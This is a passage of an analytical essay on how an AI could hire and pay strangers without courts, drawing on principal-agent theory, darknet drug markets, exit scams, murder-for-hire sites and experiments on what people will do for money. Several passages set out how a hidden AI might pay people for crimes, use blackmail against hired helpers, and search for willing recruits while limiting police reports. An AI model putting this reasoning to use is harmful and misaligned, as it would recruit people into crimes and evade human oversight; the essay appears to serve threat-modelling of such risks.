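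Holmstrom also proved that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. Basing some of the repairman's pay on a record of when he opened the machine would make his pay depend less on luck, even though the record wouldn't show that he repaired the machine well. This result favors a hirer that can easily collect and read a lot of information, as an AI can.

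Some work is hard to judge even after it is finished. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of a surgeon, whose work nobody can observe perfectly and whose results are a poor basis for pay. A surgeon who lost money whenever a patient died might refuse to treat the sickest patients. An AI hiring an electrician would have a milder version of this problem, since bad wiring can work when inspected and fail a year later.

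A hirer might try to get around this by paying for whatever part of the job it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why that can backfire. People have limited attention, so a reward for one part of a job draws effort away from the others. If a factory pays workers per item, they may make more items but of lower quality, and fail to maintain their machines. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test results feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) cited the US bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

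Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well. They also found that employers should put easily measured tasks and other tasks in separate jobs. An AI that wanted 500 photographs of a warehouse's shelves and an honest opinion of how well the staff ran it should therefore hire two people and pay only the photographer by results.

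People paid a fixed wage do good work only if they have another reason to, such as pride or wanting to keep the job. A stranger who takes one task from a website may have no such reason.

### How often the hirer has to check

Suppose an AI pays someone $25 for a task that takes $10 worth of effort. That person gains $15 by doing the work and $25 by faking it, unless the AI finds out and refuses to pay.

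Let W be the pay, c the cost of the effort and a the chance that the AI checks. Assume for now that a check always exposes a fake. Faking then earns (1 − a) × W on average, while honest work earns W − c. Honest work is at least as profitable if

W − c ≥ (1 − a) × W

which simplifies to

a ≥ c / W

With these numbers, the AI has to check at least 10/25, or 40%, of the jobs.

It can check less often if a cheat also loses future work. Call the value of that work V. The condition becomes

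a ≥ c / (W + V)

If the hired person expects to gain $75 from later jobs, the AI has to check only 10% of jobs (10/100). A regular employer can therefore check a quarter as often as someone who hires a stranger once.

Real checks make mistakes. If a check catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly rejects a share f of the honest work, then without future jobs the condition is

a ≥ c / (W × (s − f))

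A check that catches 90% of fakes and rejects 10% of honest work raises the minimum from 40% to 50%. Wrongful rejections matter because a person who may lose the money even after doing honest work has less reason to do it.

Higher pay can replace some checking, but it is an expensive way to do so for small jobs. Doubling the pay to $50 would let the AI check 20% of jobs instead of 40%. That costs an extra $25 a job and saves one check in every five jobs, so it makes sense only if a check costs more than $125. An AI that can look at a photograph for a few cents would do better to look at every photograph.

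The formula assumes that people cheat whenever they would gain from it. Many don't, so a hirer could often check less than the formula suggests. But an anonymous hirer would be unwise to rely on this, because careful people may avoid its offers, leaving it with people who are more likely to cheat.

### When a promise to pay afterward is believable

A hired person who works first takes the risk that the hirer won't pay. Without a court to enforce the deal, payment depends on whether the hirer gains from doing business again. A *self-enforcing agreement* is a deal that both sides keep because each gains more from future dealings than from cheating now.

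Suppose the finished task is worth $40 to the hirer, who has promised $25 for it. If the hirer pays, the gain is $15 and the worker will take the next job. If the hirer refuses, that saves $25 once, but the worker won't take another job from them.

Let v be the value the hirer puts on the next deal as a fraction of the present one. It is below 1 because the hirer may be impatient and because the next deal may never happen. All the future deals together are worth

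15 × (v + v² + v³ + …) = 15 × v / (1 − v)

The hirer gains by paying if this is at least $25, which is true when v is at least 25/40, or 62.5%. In general, v must be at least the pay divided by what the job is worth to the hirer. A perfectly patient hirer therefore gains by keeping the promise to pay as long as the chance that each deal is the last is at most 37.5%.

That standard isn't demanding, but a worker can't see v. The RentAHuman poster who got an Instagram follow from a worker and never paid for it presumably had no further use for that worker.

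Raising the pay to $35 would let the hirer check 29% of jobs instead of 40%, because the worker would have more to lose. But the hirer would also save more by not paying, so v would have to be at least 87.5%.

A known end date can destroy the agreement. If both sides know that the tenth job is the last, the hirer has no reason to pay for it, so the worker won't do it. The ninth job then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every job before it. In experiments, people usually cooperate for longer than this reasoning implies. Still, an AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would have only a weak reason to keep its promises, and workers who knew that would want the money first.

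Workers can protect themselves by sharing information, though this prevents occasional cheating much better than it prevents one final theft from everybody. Suppose ten people each do a job in every round, and all ten leave if the hirer cheats any of them. Cheating one person still saves $25, but the hirer now loses ten future deals a round, so the minimum v falls to about 14%. If the hirer instead cheats all ten at once, that saves $250, and the minimum goes back to 62.5%.

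### What escrow, reputation, instalments and deposits repair

With escrow, the hirer gives up the $25 before the work begins, so it can't keep the money by breaking its promise later, and v no longer matters. But a hirer that can reject good work and get a refund is as dangerous to the worker as one that never pays. A third party that holds many people's money may also steal it.

Reputation deters cheating because a cheat loses business with everyone who hears about it. It works poorly against people who can come back under a new name, unless starting over loses them money. Usually they lose it because customers pay newcomers less, or avoid them, until they have built up a record.

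Paying in instalments reduces the amount at stake. If the hirer pays $5 after each fifth of the work, a worker who leaves early has been paid only for the work already done, and a hirer who refuses the last payment saves $5 instead of $25. In the earlier example, v then needs to be only 25% for that last payment to be worthwhile. Instalments suit a month of data entry but not a single act, such as signing a document.

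A deposit puts the hired person's own money at risk. If they would lose a $75 deposit when caught cheating, the hirer only needs to check 10% of jobs, the same as when $75 of future work was at stake. But the person must have $75 and trust the hirer to return it. Fraudsters often ask job applicants for money up front, so sensible applicants would refuse.

Some people have proposed replacing the escrow company with a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it automatically when a condition is met. If the code has no flaws, no one can steal the money. But the program can't detect on its own whether a parcel has arrived, so it needs a report from a person or a device, and either side may try to corrupt that report.

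### Drug markets that worked without courts

Darknet markets are websites that people can reach only with software that hides their identity. Most sales are of drugs. A buyer sends cryptocurrency to a stranger for something that may never arrive, and neither side can complain to the police. The buyer is in the same position as a hirer who cannot sue.

The markets copied ordinary shopping sites. Buyers rate sellers, and the site usually holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Silk Road, the first modern market of this kind, opened in 2011. Nautilus reports that Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University analyzed 184,804 pieces of feedback left there over eight months. Buyers gave four or five stars in 97.8% of cases and one or two stars in 1.4%. Some of those reviews may have been too generous, as reviews on legal sites often are.

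The ratings still affected trade. In *Order without Law*, Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) studied Silk Road transactions and concluded that traders can cooperate without legal institutions. Sellers with better records charged more and sold faster, according to Ruiter's (2019) summary in *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs*. This could be partly because those sellers also had better drugs or wrote better descriptions.

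The closure of one market helped to separate the effect of a seller's rating from the seller's quality. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the largest market, shut it down and took its users' money. Many of its sellers moved to a rival, Agora, where they had to start again with no rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, could still match the sellers' accounts because each seller published the same encryption key on both sites.

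The same people selling the same drugs now had to cut their prices by up to 9% on average, with the biggest drop after seven to nine weeks. Prices recovered after about three months, which was also how long a new seller typically needed to earn a high rating. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue. Being recognizably reliable was worth about $1,650 a week to an established seller.

These effects are fairly large, and simpler statistical methods, including some that Eschenbaum and Liebert tried, show small effects or none. But the experiment comes close to isolating the value of a good reputation, and a seller who stood to lose $1,650 a week would have good reason not to steal a $100 payment.

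An AI that hires people would need a reputation for paying, which is different from a reputation for delivering. The closest evidence comes from Turkopticon, a website where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the people who posted jobs, some of whom kept the work and refused to pay. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite research by Benson and colleagues (2020), which found that when the site crashed, only employers with good ratings were affected. This was presumably because workers could no longer tell them from other employers. To keep a good rating, an AI would have to use the same name each time, and investigators could use that name to track it.

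Internet black markets relied on the people who ran them as well as on reputation. *Reputation in the Internet Black Market*, a study of cannabis listings, therefore goes too far in concluding that reputation was enough to make deals self-enforcing. *Crypto communities as legal orders* describes the elaborate rules and enforcement that Silk Road developed. A later market, AlphaBay, had moderators who settled disputes that buyers and sellers couldn't take to court. One of them, Bryan Herrell, received an 11-year prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Colorado Man Sentenced to 11 Years in Prison for Moderating Disputes*.

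*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) notes that some sellers on Agora avoided escrow by telling buyers to release the money before the drugs arrived. This benefits both sellers with strong reputations and sellers who are about to disappear with the money.

### Operators who stole the deposits

The people who held the money were often less reliable than the sellers. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers 31 markets from 2011 to 2019. Of the 24 that closed in that time, 12 ended in an *exit scam*, in which the operators shut the site and kept their users' money. Police raided nine, and the operators of the other three closed them voluntarily.

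Evolution's operators took about $34 million. They had a reputation for professionalism, and users needed two or three days to realize what was happening. Shared information can't prevent this kind of theft, because the operators cheat everyone at once and don't need anyone's business afterward.

In theory, an operator will stay honest as long as future fees are worth more than the deposits. Incognito Market's owner, Rui-Siang Lin, charged sellers 5% and made more than $6 million between October 2020 and March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*. That is about $150,000 a month. When he closed the site, he stole at least $1 million, roughly seven months' income. On those figures, stealing made sense only if he expected to be out of business within about seven months.

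Krebs on Security (2024) reported that Lin then threatened to publish his customers' records unless each user paid him between $100 and $20,000. Escrow had protected buyers and sellers from each other, but it had also given Lin a record of their crimes.

The end of Abacus Market in 2025 fits the theory too. In June police seized its rival Archetyp, and many of Archetyp's users moved to Abacus, which had its best month ever, with $6.3 million in sales. Within weeks users couldn't withdraw their money, daily deposits fell from about $230,000 to $13,000, and the site was gone. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* suggests that the operators feared they were next. After the seizure they could expect less time in business, and the new users had increased the amount they could steal. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, doesn't rule out that police secretly seized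 the site.

Agora is harder to explain. Its operators were anonymous and were leaving the business, so they had a strong financial reason to steal users' money. Instead, they announced the closure in advance and gave the money back. Some people keep promises that, according to the theory, they should break, but nobody could have known beforehand that Agora's operators were among them.

All this theft didn't stop the trade. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total sales recovered within nine days of a closure on average, and that about two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same new site. Buyers seem to have accepted occasional losses, which is easier when each purchase is small. An AI could likewise accept the risk of losing $50 in an illegal escrow service, but if it had saved up to pay for a single expensive crime, it could lose everything.

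### Murder-for-hire sites

Websites that offer contract killings look like drug markets but lack the repeat purchases, chance to inspect the goods and customer reviews that make drug markets work. Roddy and Holt (2020), in *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online*, examined 24 sites that advertised violence for hire, 20 of them on the darknet. The advertisers tried to win trust by claiming links to the mafia or the military, and they charged more for basic services than people pay offline.

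The best-known of these sites, Besa Mafia, was a fraud. VICE reports that it usually charged $5,000 to $20,000 and received thousands of orders over the years, under several site names, even though people had quickly identified it as a scam. In 2016 a British researcher and another hacker broke into its messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that investigators had found no killings that resulted from customers' payments.

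The operators stalled customers with excuses. In VICE's *How I Accidentally Ended Up in a Secret Battle*, one of the journalists who later monitored the messages recalls claims that the hitman had got lost or the victim was too well protected. The journalists passed 175 orders to the police, which led to 34 arrests and 28 convictions. One customer, Kristy Felkins, had sent about $5,000 in Bitcoin. She got no refund and went to prison for five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman* (2023).

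The sites were still dangerous because their customers really wanted people killed. Stephen Allwine, an American who had tried to have his wife killed through Besa Mafia, murdered her himself in 2016.

People who pay for a killing offline usually approach someone they already know or use a friend as a go-between. Roddy and Holt cite Australian research in which most customers paid the full price in advance, and suggest that trust between customer and hired killer made this possible. An AI that contacted strangers would have no such relationship. Like Besa Mafia's customers, it would pay first and have no way to complain.

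Hired people take the same risk when they work before being paid, and some people recruited online for sabotage in Europe never received their pay.

### Checking the work in practice

Most of what an AI might pay for would be much easier to check than a murder. Companies that buy large numbers of small online tasks have long used two methods to check the work.

The first is to mix in questions whose answers the company already knows. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions has a 3% chance of getting five right. But a careful worker who is right 80% of the time would get all five right only a third of the time, so a company that demanded perfection would reject most of its good workers. Longer tests work better because they can allow some mistakes and still catch most guessers. With 20 hidden questions and a pass mark of 14, about 91% of the careful workers pass and only 6% of the guessers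 do. The same idea works for some physical tasks. An AI that sent someone to inspect a row of buildings could include one it already had recent pictures of.

Another method is to give the same question to several people and take the majority answer. If three people work independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Paying three people instead of one therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and paying five would cut it to about 6%.

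The calculation fails if the answers aren't independent. If one person secretly runs two of the three accounts, that person always wins the vote, and the hirer pays three times as much for the original 80%. Workers who don't know each other can also make the same mistakes because they use the same software. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a summarizing task. An AI that hired three people for a human opinion might instead get three answers from the same language model.

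Giving the same job to several people is also useless for most physical work. Only one person can deliver a parcel, for example. The hirer can ask for a photograph that records the time and place, as several posters on RentAHuman did. This is cheap and stops lazy cheats, but people can fake both the picture and the location.

The AI could pay a second person to check the work, but that raises the cost and creates a new opportunity to cheat. Suppose the AI pays an inspector $5 to confirm that the $25 job is done. The worker saves $10 of effort by skipping the job, so the worker could pay the inspector $6 to lie and both would be better off. The AI can make such deals harder by choosing the inspector at random and not telling the worker who it is. That may not help much in a small town or a trade where everyone knows everyone.

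### Faked photographs

Generative AI has made photographs much weaker evidence. At the end of 2025 a DoorDash customer in Austin, Texas, reported that a driver had marked an order delivered and sent an apparently AI-generated picture of the food at his front door. DoorDash removed the driver's account. Earlier that year an Airbnb host in New York claimed that a guest had caused more than £12,000 of damage, and sent apparently altered pictures of a cracked table. Airbnb first told the guest to pay more than £5,000, but dropped the claim after she appealed.

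The victims uncovered both fakes because they had been there. The customer could open his front door and look, and the guest knew what the table had looked like. An AI that sent a stranger to an empty building would have only the picture to judge the work by.

Companies that receive documents in bulk have seen a similar change. AppZen, which makes software for checking expense claims, told the *Financial Times* that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. The figure covers only the fakes that AppZen caught, and the company has a commercial interest in drawing attention to them.

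When the evidence that a job was done is weaker, the hirer has to check more jobs. In the earlier example, a hirer whose checks caught 90% of fakes had to check half of all jobs. If better fakes cut the catch rate to 50%, the hirer would have to check every job. If the rate fell any lower, even checking every job would not make a $25 job safe, and the hirer would have to pay more or offer future work.

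Records that the hired person doesn't control are safer to rely on. The researchers in the Swedish vaccination trials used a national register, and a company can use a courier's tracking system or the recipient's signature. An AI working openly for a business would have access to many such records. A hidden AI would have access to fewer, and each time it asked someone to confirm the work, another person would learn about the job.

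### What cheap attention can and can't replace

Human managers check only a sample of the work because their time is expensive. An AI could read every message, compare every photograph with earlier ones and notice when two accounts share a writing style. If the work is digital, it could test all of it. It could also keep track of thousands of workers and offer the reliable ones more jobs, which they would risk losing if they did poor work. For cheap and frequent tasks, these measures would solve most of the problem of getting work done as ordered without being able to sue.

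Current AI managers haven't been this strict. Luna, which runs the shop in San Francisco, forgot its own attendance policy, and customers talked Claudius into selling at a loss. A hired person could similarly talk an AI into accepting poor work. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but if thousands of copies of one model share a weakness, a trick that works on one copy will work on all of them.

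Attention helps less with expert work, although this varies by field. An AI may judge a computer program or a contract better than most human managers could. But it can't tell from a photograph whether a weld is sound or what a plumber left behind a wall. It could hire a second expert to inspect the work, but it would have to pay an expert's price and decide whom to believe if the two disagreed.

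Supervision also does little to prevent a betrayal that pays better than the job. An AI could watch the balance of a front person's account every second and still be unable to stop a withdrawal. To keep $100,000 safe there without a court, it has to make staying honest worth more than $100,000 to that person. If the arrangement has a 1% chance of ending each month, that would take payments of about $1,000 a month, even for someone who didn't mind waiting for the money. Someone who was impatient, or who expected the police to close the account soon, would want more.

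Criminals often deter betrayal with blackmail. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, filmed the people he bribed. A hidden AI might keep evidence against the people it hired, as Incognito's owner did with his customers. But publishing the evidence could lead investigators to the AI as well, and the hired person could go to the police first and offer to help them.

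## What people will do to others for money in experiments

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure m, the moral cost in the earlier condition for accepting an offer, by paying volunteers to let something bad happen to someone else. The act is legal and takes a few seconds, and a university guarantees the money. That removes the effort, the risk of punishment and the doubt about payment, which leaves

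W ≥ m

The lowest payment a person accepts in such an experiment is therefore a fairly direct measure of that person's moral cost.

### Ten euros or a mouse

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which took place in Bonn in 2012 with 787 participants. Some of them could either take €10 (about $13) and a mouse would die, or take nothing and it would live. The instructions, quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), described a young, healthy mouse that could expect to live for about two years. Participants read how the mouse would be gassed and watched a 30-second video.

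The mice were left over from animal research, and their laboratories would otherwise have killed them all. The researchers bought every mouse that a participant saved. According to the University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), many hundreds of mice survived because of the study.

Other participants had to bargain. In a two-sided market, one buyer and one seller had three minutes to agree on how to split €20. If they agreed, both got their share and the mouse died. In a many-sided market, seven buyers faced nine sellers, so at least two sellers ended each round without a deal. Both markets ran for ten rounds, but only one round, chosen at random, counted.

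| Condition | Accepted €10 or less | Refused throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 45.9% | 27.1% refused even €50 |
| Two-sided market | 72.2% | 22.2% never traded |
| Many-sided market | 75.9% | 24.1% never traded |

The 27.1% comes from a separate group, who marked which prices they would accept on a rising list. So for five times the money, roughly another quarter of people agreed to let the mouse die, and roughly a quarter still refused. *Of Mice, Morality and Markets* quotes Falk and Szech, who speculate that those who refused were following a rule, like Kant's principle that some things have a dignity that puts them above any price.

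The price of a mouse's life fell as the many-sided market went on, and averaged €5.10 according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech saw no such decline when people traded shopping vouchers, and concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that traders share the guilt, see other people trading, and tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't.

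*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites later research which found that people who took the money tended to be less agreeable and more Machiavellian, meaning more unemotional and detached from conventional morality. This is some evidence against the objection, raised by some readers, that the experiment showed little about morals because many people regard mice as pests, which an Econlib commenter noted exterminators kill for a living. Owning a pet made no difference, and neither did disposable income. The participants were mostly students, though, so the study can't show what someone facing eviction would do.

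### Whether the market made people worse

In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) argued that the data support the opposite conclusion, that people behaved better in a market than outside one. Shoppers rarely haggle. They see a price and decide whether to pay it, as they do when choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. The people who decided alone did the same, so Breyer and Weimann considered theirs the true market decision. Two people bargaining over €20 were, in their view, more like a union and an employer negotiating wages.

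Breyer and Weimann also found that 45.9% of the mice died when people decided alone and 47.7% died in the two-sided market. The market looks much worse in the table because the 72.2% includes everyone who agreed to €10 or less even once in ten rounds.

Falk and Szech's answer was that a trade needs two willing people, so if traders had kept the standards of people deciding alone, only about 21% of the mice (0.459 × 0.459) should have died. Breyer and Weimann replied that only one partner needs to accept a small share, because someone who would accept €5 can leave €15 for a partner who wouldn't accept €10. This seems right, and it applies to any job that needs several people, because a hirer can use the money saved on those with few scruples to pay the others more.

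An AI that wants to hire people could either name a price or haggle, so it matters little here whether the bargaining counts as a market. A more serious criticism is that Falk and Szech changed several things at once. For example, people who decided alone made one decision, while the traders made ten.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the two. Participants in Zurich could either take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers give 60 francs (about $65) to a charity that pays for leprosy operations in India. In a separate group, 61 of 62 expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate. The table shows the share of participants who would accept 10 francs or less.

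| | Asked once | Asked ten times, lowest answer | Asked ten times, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing the 41.2% of people asked once with the 74.5% of traders asked ten times reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when people were asked the same number of times, the market made no significant difference.

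The share of people accepting 10 francs or less stayed about the same from round to round, so repetition didn't make people steadily greedier, but many changed their answers between rounds. About 40% of those outside the market gave the same answer all ten times, and they were no more willing than people asked once. Among the others, 42% would accept 10 francs or less based on their strictest answer, and 89% based on their most lenient one. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who had behaved well in one round may have felt entitled to behave worse in another.

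Someone who refuses an offer once may accept it if asked again. When asked once, 38% of people outside the market turned down even 20 francs, but when asked ten times, only 21% refused every time. The participants knew that only one of their ten answers would count, which may have made each answer feel less serious. Repeating a real offer to the same person for months might annoy them rather than change their mind.

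The largest study, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), tested the effect of competition, which is only one feature of markets. Forty-five research teams each designed an experiment, and the organizers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. Competition made behavior worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The results varied a lot with the design. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behavior in about 30% of such experiments. Competition had no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly.

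The claim that markets corrupt people is therefore much weaker. The critics accept the simpler finding that about two in five people will take roughly €10 to let something happen that they and their peers think is wrong. The share was similar in three experiments, at 46% and 40% in Bonn and 41% in Zurich, although one involved a mouse and the other two involved sick people.

### When refusing changes nothing

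The other Bonn experiment was part of a study of shared responsibility. Falk and colleagues put people in groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person chose whether to have the mice killed in return for €10, without knowing what the others would do. If even one person chose to, all eight mice were killed.

In groups of eight, 58.6% of people chose to kill, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone about one mouse. Every group contained at least one person who took the money, which was enough to kill all the group's mice. This would probably have happened even if being in a group had made nobody more willing to kill. If 46% of people are willing, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.54^8, or about 0.7%.

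People in a group have less reason to refuse because refusing saves the mice only if the other seven refuse as well. Let r be the chance that this happens. For someone who cares about results, the moral cost counts only to that extent, so the condition becomes

W ≥ r × m

Suppose someone would want €50 to kill the mice if the decision were theirs alone. In a group, they would take €10 if they thought there was at most a 20% chance that refusing would make a difference. Consistent with this, participants who thought they were unlikely to make a difference took the money far more often, though 17.9% of those who were certain they made no difference still refused.

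The researchers then repeated the experiment with donations to a charity for children with cancer. People took €10 instead of giving the charity €15 in 39.7% of cases when they decided alone, and in 58.3% when they were in groups of eight. When the groups learned that someone had destroyed their donation and unexpectedly had to choose again, 70.8% took the money. In another version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, and only two of 30 groups saved the donation.

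Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses before it went bankrupt in 2001, later described the same excuse. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this didn't excuse what he did.

A newer experiment shows how strong the excuse can be. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), five buyers and five sellers made trades, each of which canceled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Some trades were worth only a few cents to each trader. 16% of people tried to make these trades when nobody could trade more than once, compared with 83% when any trader could take over all the others' trades.

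Traders in both kinds of market considered the trades about equally inappropriate, so they hadn't changed their minds about right and wrong. The researchers also ran a market only with people whose scruples were close to average. The results were just as bad, so a few ruthless traders weren't to blame. People traded more when they believed others would trade anyway.

Ziegler and colleagues found some decline in morals even when each person could trade only once and people deciding alone were asked just as often. This conflicts with the Zurich result, so whether markets erode morals is not fully settled. They also cite Bartling and Özdemir's finding that people don't use the excuse when a social norm clearly condemns the act. The excuse might therefore fail for serious violence, which almost everyone condemns.

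The excuse that someone else will do it anyway fits gig work much better than work only one person can do. Someone who sees that 100 people have applied for a dubious errand can reasonably think that refusing won't stop it, but the only guard with a key to a building can't. A person whom nobody can replace has more moral reason to refuse, and also has the most power to hold out for more money.

### Money against a stranger's pain

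Psychologists have also tested whether people will take money to hurt a person they have just met. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), volunteers in Cambridge received £20 and were told that another participant would get 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, they could spend up to £1 to weaken it, with the full £1 canceling it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the money they had kept by up to ten.

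The volunteers had met the other participant, who was really the researchers' assistant, and had felt a mild shock themselves. They watched a recording of the assistant's hand reacting to real shocks and thought it was live.

All the participants kept some of the £20, and on average they kept £12.52. If all the multipliers from one to ten were equally likely, they could expect to take home about £69. A separate group, who only read a short description and said what they would do, imagined keeping £1.53. Of 88 other people the researchers had asked for a prediction, 74% thought people would cause less harm when the shocks were real.

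Only 20 people faced the real choice, so £12.52 is a rough estimate. The study also doesn't show that real money removed people's scruples. In one version, FeldmanHall and colleagues had volunteers meet the assistant, feel the shock and go through all 20 rounds with imaginary money. These volunteers kept about as much as the people who were offered real money. Short written questions seem to make people sound kinder than they are, perhaps because the moral rule is easier to picture than the money. This possible bias is another reason to doubt the German survey in which unvaccinated people demanded thousands of euros for an injection.

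In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014), people chose between different sums of money and different numbers of painful shocks. Sometimes they would receive the shocks themselves, and sometimes an anonymous stranger would. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, so someone who would accept a shock for £1 would usually want more than £1 to give the same shock to somebody else.

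The two results are compatible because people can demand more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt themselves, and still accept when the offer is high enough. The Cambridge volunteers gave up £1 to cancel a shock, but the multiplier meant that this cost them about £5.50 in expected winnings.

### When an offer of money makes things worse

For some values, money counts against an offer, although everything above assumes that it counts at least slightly in favor. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participant's own side to give up something important, such as land or refugees' right to return. Some versions added a large material benefit, such as years of financial aid. In others, the opposing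 side made a painful symbolic concession.

Among people who considered the issue sacred, meaning that no benefit could justify a compromise, adding money increased anger and support for violent opposition. A symbolic concession with no material value reduced both. This is one of the few cases in which words could achieve something that payment makes harder.

In the earlier formula, the offer itself raises m for such people, so a higher wage can make them less likely to accept. They may also be more likely to report the offer, because it insulted them. But the experiment measured reactions to a political settlement that affected a whole people. It didn't test whether someone would secretly betray a cause for cash, which many people have done.

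Sacred values therefore protect a society best when everyone has to agree, as in a peace settlement that voters must approve. They offer less protection against a hirer who needs only one guard or clerk and can move on to someone who doesn't hold the value.

### From the laboratory to a serious crime

These results don't show that two in five people would commit a serious crime for a modest sum. The experiments removed nearly everything that deters people from crime. Participants couldn't go to prison, they were certain to be paid, and they only pressed a button while somebody else gassed the mouse. They did know the consequences, but in other experiments some people preferred not to know.

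The harm was also mild. In the shock experiment, the supposed victim had signed a consent form. No ethics committee would let researchers pay people to injure anyone, and many studies avoid giving the victim any shocks. In *Brain Activation Features in Response to the Expectation of Receiving Rewards*, for example, an assistant played the victim and received no shocks.

The university's involvement probably also made the choice feel less wrong, because participants could assume that scientists wouldn't let them do anything terrible. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s suggest how much this can matter. In one version, 65% of participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock when a scientist told them to continue. When an ordinary man gave the orders instead, 20% did. An anonymous account run by software would have even less authority, unless it claimed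 to act for a respectable organization.

The small payments could make these experiments understate what people will do for money. Falk and Szech offered at most €50, while a principal with money could offer €50,000. Nobody knows how many of the 27.1% who refused €50 would also have refused the larger sum, or how many were following a rule that no sum could make them break.

People differ widely in what they will do for money, and this is the finding that carries over best from these experiments. Some people wanted almost no money for an act that others in the same room refused to do for any amount offered. There is no evidence that these differences shrink when the act is worse.

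### The least reluctant people

The argument about markets and morals is mostly about averages, which matter for a product that millions of people buy. But someone who wants to hire one person cares about the lowest price at which anybody will do the job.

The group experiment with mice shows how much the two can differ. Falk and colleagues used people's choices and beliefs to estimate the moral cost of killing eight mice. They set aside the roughly 13.6% who seemed to follow a strict rule, and assumed that the logarithms of everyone else's costs followed a bell curve. The table is calculated from their estimates.

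| Person | Moral cost of killing eight mice |
|---|---|
| Average | €71 |
| Median | €39 |
| Least reluctant 10% | under €10 |
| Least reluctant 1% | under €3.20 |
| Least reluctant 0.1% | under €1.40 |

The average is more than 50 times the price the least reluctant person in a thousand would accept. Suppose the moral costs of some serious crime had a distribution of the same shape but averaged €1 million. Half of people would then want more than about €550,000 to commit it, but one in a hundred would want less than €44,000 and one in a thousand less than €19,000.

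These are illustrations rather than estimates. The researchers fitted the curve to data from 128 people, mostly students, so it provides almost no evidence about the rarest kind of person. For a murder, the gap between ordinary people and the least reluctant could be far larger, because most people find killing unthinkable and a few have no objection to it.

People with few scruples also choose jobs that others avoid. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Schneider, Brun and Weber in which morally questionable work came to pay more and attracted particular kinds of people. A hirer might therefore not need to identify unscrupulous workers, because some would apply.

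Ordinary people's decency is hard to rely on as a defense if an AI can reach enough people. If one person in 100,000 would do a job and an AI could reach a million people, about ten of them would do it. Persuading half of them to refuse would still leave five.

People with few moral objections to a job will do it for less money, but they still want enough to make up for the risk of prison, and they have the same reasons as anyone else to doubt that a stranger will pay.

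An AI also can't know in advance how much money someone would need to do something they think is wrong, so it has to make offers to find out. At the earlier rate of one police report for every 100 refusals, searching for one person in a million would produce about 10,000 reports, while searching for one in a hundred would produce about one. An AI that had to stay hidden therefore couldn't search for the person who would accept the least, and would have to pay someone more typical much more.

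The people the AI found might also make bad employees. Those who let the mouse die were more Machiavellian on average, and someone who feels little guilt about harming a stranger may also feel little about cheating an anonymous employer. The AI could pay such people less because they have fewer moral objections, but it would spend some of the savings on checking their work.

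## What strangers hired online have done in sabotage and violence

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its intelligence services have paid people across Europe to commit vandalism, arson and other crimes, usually without meeting them. Unlike the people in Bonn who let a mouse die for €10, these recruits risk prison and can't be sure they will be paid. This is the closest real case to an AI paying people to commit crimes, because the employer is far away, hides its identity and can't sue anyone who doesn't do the job.

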